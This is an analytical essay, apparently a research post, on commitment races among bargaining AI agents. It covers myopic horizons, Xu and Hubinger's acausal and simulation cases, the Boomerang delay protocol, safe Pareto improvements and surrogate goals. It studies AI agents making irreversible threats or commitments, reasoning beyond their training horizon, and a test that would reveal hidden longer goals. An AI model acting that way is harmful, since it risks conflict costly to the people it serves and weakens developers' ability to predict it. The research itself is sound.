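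Myopic training still has some effect on a model that works out for itself that binding is valuable. If the model signs contracts during training and the overseer disapproves, training makes both signing and the reasoning that led to it less likely. But the effect weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. In the split, 1,000 updates on single-step rewards reduce signing from 50% to about 1%, while another 1,000 reduce it only to about 0.5%. Training has no direct effect on whether the agent uses a binding device that it never used in training.

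A developer could test for this difference by having an agent trained on single steps play the buyer in the version of the hold-up game where the buyer can pay to make its option firm. The test works only if no such device appeared in training. If the agent pays only when paying would improve the deal, its own horizon is longer than the one in its training rewards.

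## What a short horizon still removes from the commitment-race argument

Suppose a developer manages to build an agent that cares only about the current episode. The agent would still sign the contract in the split of 10, but it would have no reason to make some of the commitments that worried Kokotajlo.

### Sorting commitments by when the reply comes

| Commitment | When the reply pays off | Does the agent have a reason to make it? |
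|---|---|---|
| Altering oneself to punish bullies one may meet years later | Years later | No |
| Refusing a low offer so that next week's suppliers concede | In later episodes | No |
| Adopting a new decision theory for every future bargain | Partly today, mostly later | Only for today's bargains |
| Threatening another player in a board game | Within a few moves | Yes |
| Signing a contract to demand 7 out of 10 | Before the episode ends | Yes |

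The first row describes Kokotajlo's two AIs. The board game is also from *The Commitment Races problem*. In that anecdote, a friend announced that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. In another, a toddler threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The friend and the toddler both wanted a reply within moments, so a short horizon would not have stopped either of them. Kokotajlo made the move anyway. The toddler's parents were safe because she had no way to bind herself to her threat, and Kokotajlo remarked that things could have gone very badly if she had been able to make any threat credible.

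The third row is harder to classify. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it is in. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thought agents would have strong incentives to do it as early as possible. A short-horizon agent has such an incentive only for the commitments that affect its current counterparties, but it may be unable to make those without making the rest.

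A commitment can therefore affect later episodes even if the agent made it only for today's gain. Suppose the supplier would wait for a one-day contract to expire, but would give in to a permanent rule that the company's agents always demand 7. Adopting the rule costs 1, so today's agent gets 6 instead of 5. The company then has 20 more negotiations, and in ten of them the supplier has also bound itself to 7. Under the rule, those ten fail and the other ten bring in 7 each, for a total of 70. Without the rule, the company would have accepted 3 in the ten where the supplier was bound and 5 in the others, for a total of 80, which is 10 more than it gets with the rule.

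A short horizon also changes which threats an agent gives in to. Suppose a supplier threatens to raise its prices next month, which would cost the company 4, unless the agent accepts 3 instead of 5. A far-sighted agent would give up 2 to save 4, but an agent with episode-level myopia refuses. A supplier that knows this has no reason to make the threat. If the supplier doesn't know this and has already bound itself to carry out the threat, the company loses 4.

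The commitments that remain are better informed in one way. Kokotajlo's AIs commit before they know whom they will face, while the purchasing agent knows its supplier and what the part is worth. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two AIs can make commitments, seek information about each other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities, until each knows which program the other has chosen to bargain with. The purchasing agent, however, has only an afternoon to think.

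### Reasons that reach past the horizon

An agent can have a reason to affect later episodes even if it doesn't care about them. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent declines a reward because it takes its own restraint as evidence that its predecessor held back too. The same reasoning could lead an agent to maintain a reputation.

Suppose today's agent can give up 1 to publish proof that it held firm, and this proof leads tomorrow's supplier to concede 7 instead of 5. Publishing doesn't improve today's deal. But if the agent takes its own choice as evidence that yesterday's agent also published, it may expect a better deal today. Yesterday's proof would be worth 2 to it, so it publishes if doing so makes it at least 50 percentage points more confident that the proof exists. In Xu and Hubinger's button example, a predecessor's restraint is worth 10, so the threshold is only 10 points.

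This assumes that an agent's actions affect rewards in the next episode, that successive agents reason alike, and that they treat their choices as evidence about each other. It also assumes that the agent doesn't yet know what its predecessor did. Once today's supplier has conceded or refused, the agent can mostly infer whether yesterday's agent published, so its own choice adds little evidence, though an updateless agent might still publish.

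Another case depends on the agent not knowing which time step it is in. Xu and Hubinger imagined a button that gives the agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts more than a 10% probability on being past that step will not press it. Similarly, suppose an agent loses 1 point by binding itself, and the binding gives 2 points to every agent after the thousandth episode, including the agent that made it if it is also past that point. An agent will then bind itself if it thinks it is more likely than not to be past the thousandth episode.

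For this to motivate Kokotajlo's AIs, they would have to be unsure whether their meeting was years away or already happening. Telling an agent the date would usually remove that uncertainty. But a commenter on the post pointed out that an agent can be certain about its situation and still believe it is in a simulation, so developers would have to instil quite a specific belief. Another commenter expected training to do little to discourage such reasoning, because the reasoning would tend to recommend the same behaviour that training rewards.

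Uncertainty about which payoff it will receive can also remove an agent's reason to bind itself. Xu and Hubinger described two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma, with a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions. Each player then expects the average of the two payoffs, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In the split of 10, an agent equally likely to receive either side's share would expect 5 with or without the contract, so it would not pay 1 to sign it.

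In Xu and Hubinger's third case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One gives the agent 1 point and ends the environment, while the other takes 1 point from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. The agent might press the second if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. If tomorrow's purchasing agent reasoned this way, today's agent could credibly promise a supplier a payment tomorrow without any binding device. Today's agent would have to be able to predict tomorrow's agent and have some control over whether it runs.

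None of these cases applies to an agent that knows the date and considers only what its own actions cause before its horizon ends, so a short horizon does remove that agent's reasons to prepare for distant bargains. But knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't establish this, because myopia doesn't determine what the agent wants. Xu and Hubinger noted that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. For example, an agent could want to register as many permanent commitments as possible by this evening. Xu and Hubinger thought cases like this were unlikely to matter in practice.

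### Shortening the horizon further

Races within an episode need another remedy. A developer could shorten the horizon so that any gain from the counterparty's reply comes after the horizon ends. The agent would then ignore the gain from an even split as well as the gain from committing first, so it would have no reason to negotiate if sending an offer had even a slight downside.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent is less damaging. An agent that always counts rewards up to three steps ahead won't sign the contract at step 2, but it will make an ordinary offer at step 4. This works only if binding takes longer than making an offer. If the agent can send a demand and proof of its binding in one message at step 4, no horizon can prevent the binding without also preventing the offer.

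A developer that does this alone also puts its agent at a disadvantage. When both sides could bind themselves for free, each expected 4.2 in the mixed equilibrium. If the supplier knows that the agent will not bind itself, it can bind itself to 7 and leave the agent with 3. This removes the risk of impasse, but only the agent's side loses by it. If both sides have shorter horizons, each gets 5.

An agent does not normally choose its own horizon. If offered a shorter one before the talks began, an agent that still valued the payment at step 6 would accept only if the supplier's horizon were shortened too.

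### A delay before commitments bind

The proposed Boomerang protocol would make all commitments tentative at first. It relies on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, to record when each party publishes a commitment. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, its maker submits a concealed, unchangeable decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals that decision afterward. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which gives its maker a reason to keep the decision secret. A party's decision may depend on another party's only if the other party's commitment becomes final first.

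Suppose the agent publishes a demand for 7, and one second later the supplier publishes its own demand for 7 without having seen the agent's. Without a delay, the talks would fail. Under the protocol, the agent can decide to keep its demand, and the supplier can decide to withdraw its own unless the agent withdraws. The agent then gets 7 and the supplier gets 3.

Each side would still like to publish first. If both publish as soon as they can and the later one always gives way, a party that is first with probability f has an expected payoff of 3 + 4f. This is higher than the original race's 4.2 only if f is above 0.3, so a much slower party would prefer the original race.

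The first party may also demand more than 7 if it expects the other to give way. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes a similar problem with waiting to see the other side's commitment. Alice's program could demand more from Bob if he looks at it before choosing his own, because looking suggests he will adapt to her demands. Bob might therefore commit without looking, despite the risk of conflict. Under the protocol, the supplier could likewise refuse to make its decision depend on the agent's, hoping the agent will back down.

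A patient supplier might do this to build a reputation for ruthlessness, one of the protocol's unsolved problems, but a short-horizon agent has no such motive. If its supplier has already bound itself, the agent would accept a rule that turns an impasse into a payoff of 3.

But the delay has to fit within the episode. In the split of 10, a contract signed at step 2 can affect the supplier's reply at step 5 only if it becomes final within three steps. With a longer delay, an agent whose horizon ends at step 6 would gain nothing from the system and would look for a faster device elsewhere. The protocol therefore works only if outside commitments are less convenient, more expensive or less credible. The other participants could penalise agents that make them, but a short-horizon agent would ignore any penalty that came after its horizon. It would also have no reason to help set up a system that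 won't be ready until next year.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach keeps the parties' demands the same but reduces the harm when those demands clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how people who delegate a game to representatives could change their instructions so that no one does worse, however the representatives play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni defines such improvements more generally as changes to the parties' strategies that leave everyone at least as well off as before, whatever the original strategies were.

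One kind is a renegotiation program. It starts with its original demand. If the demands clash and the other side also uses such a program, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts if the two proposals match. For instance, two AIs could agree to simulate a war and honour the result. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, which was a difficulty with Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair demands.

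In the split of 10, suppose the parties agree that after a clash between two demands of 7, each will get 3 instead of nothing, and they will give up the other 4. If each still binds itself 40% of the time, each party's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 4.68. But a clash is now less costly, so both have more reason to bind themselves:

| What each gets after a clash | Expected payoff if each still binds 40% of the time | How often each binds after adjusting | Expected payoff after adjusting |
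|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 40% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 4.36 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 67% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 100% | 3.00 |

The improvement is safe for any given pair of demands, but it can leave the parties worse off by changing what they demand. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. He discusses two conditions that might prevent it. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

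The adjusted payoffs in the table can satisfy the first condition but not the second. If the parties choose their programs independently, neither can respond to whether the other takes part, but each can still demand more because it expects the other to take part. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary. In this game, the value is 4.68 or 3 depending on whether that condition holds.

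DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Their method leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands, which in the split means at least 3. They assume the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Each agent must also expect the other not to bargain harder against those who take part. Two companies' agents may struggle to verify each other's programs this thoroughly in an afternoon.

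A short-horizon agent would accept the fallback if the payoff arrived before its horizon, since 3 is better than nothing. But it would demand more than it would have without the fallback. If it can choose freely, it will bind itself more often, and a longer horizon would not change this if it still covered only the same bargain. To keep the agent's demands from rising, its company would have to fix them before the agent knew about the fallback.

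Surrogate goals also have to be in place early. A surrogate goal makes an agent respond to a threat of something harmless as it would to a threat against its real goals. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of a threat to simulate clouds. If the harmless threat works equally well and is slightly easier to carry out, an opponent will prefer it, and nobody suffers much if bargaining fails. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, discuss how to build such goals into agents based on language models.

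DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A short-horizon agent might adopt one at the start of an episode to deflect a threat that its counterparty could carry out during that episode. It would have no reason to adopt one for the sake of later episodes, so its developer would have to install the goal.

Some attempts to prevent commitment races could also stop an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. Xu and Hubinger wanted agents that never turn themselves into another type of agent, and a strict version of this rule would have that effect. DiGiovanni gives a similar example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when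 the AI cannot reach any humans.

A short-horizon agent could create the same problem through an ordinary deal. It would make a permanent, unconditional demand to win an extra 1 today, even if this prevented its successors from ever using a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes testing whether current models make such commitments without considering safer alternatives. He reports that, in his team's experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with substantial background material.
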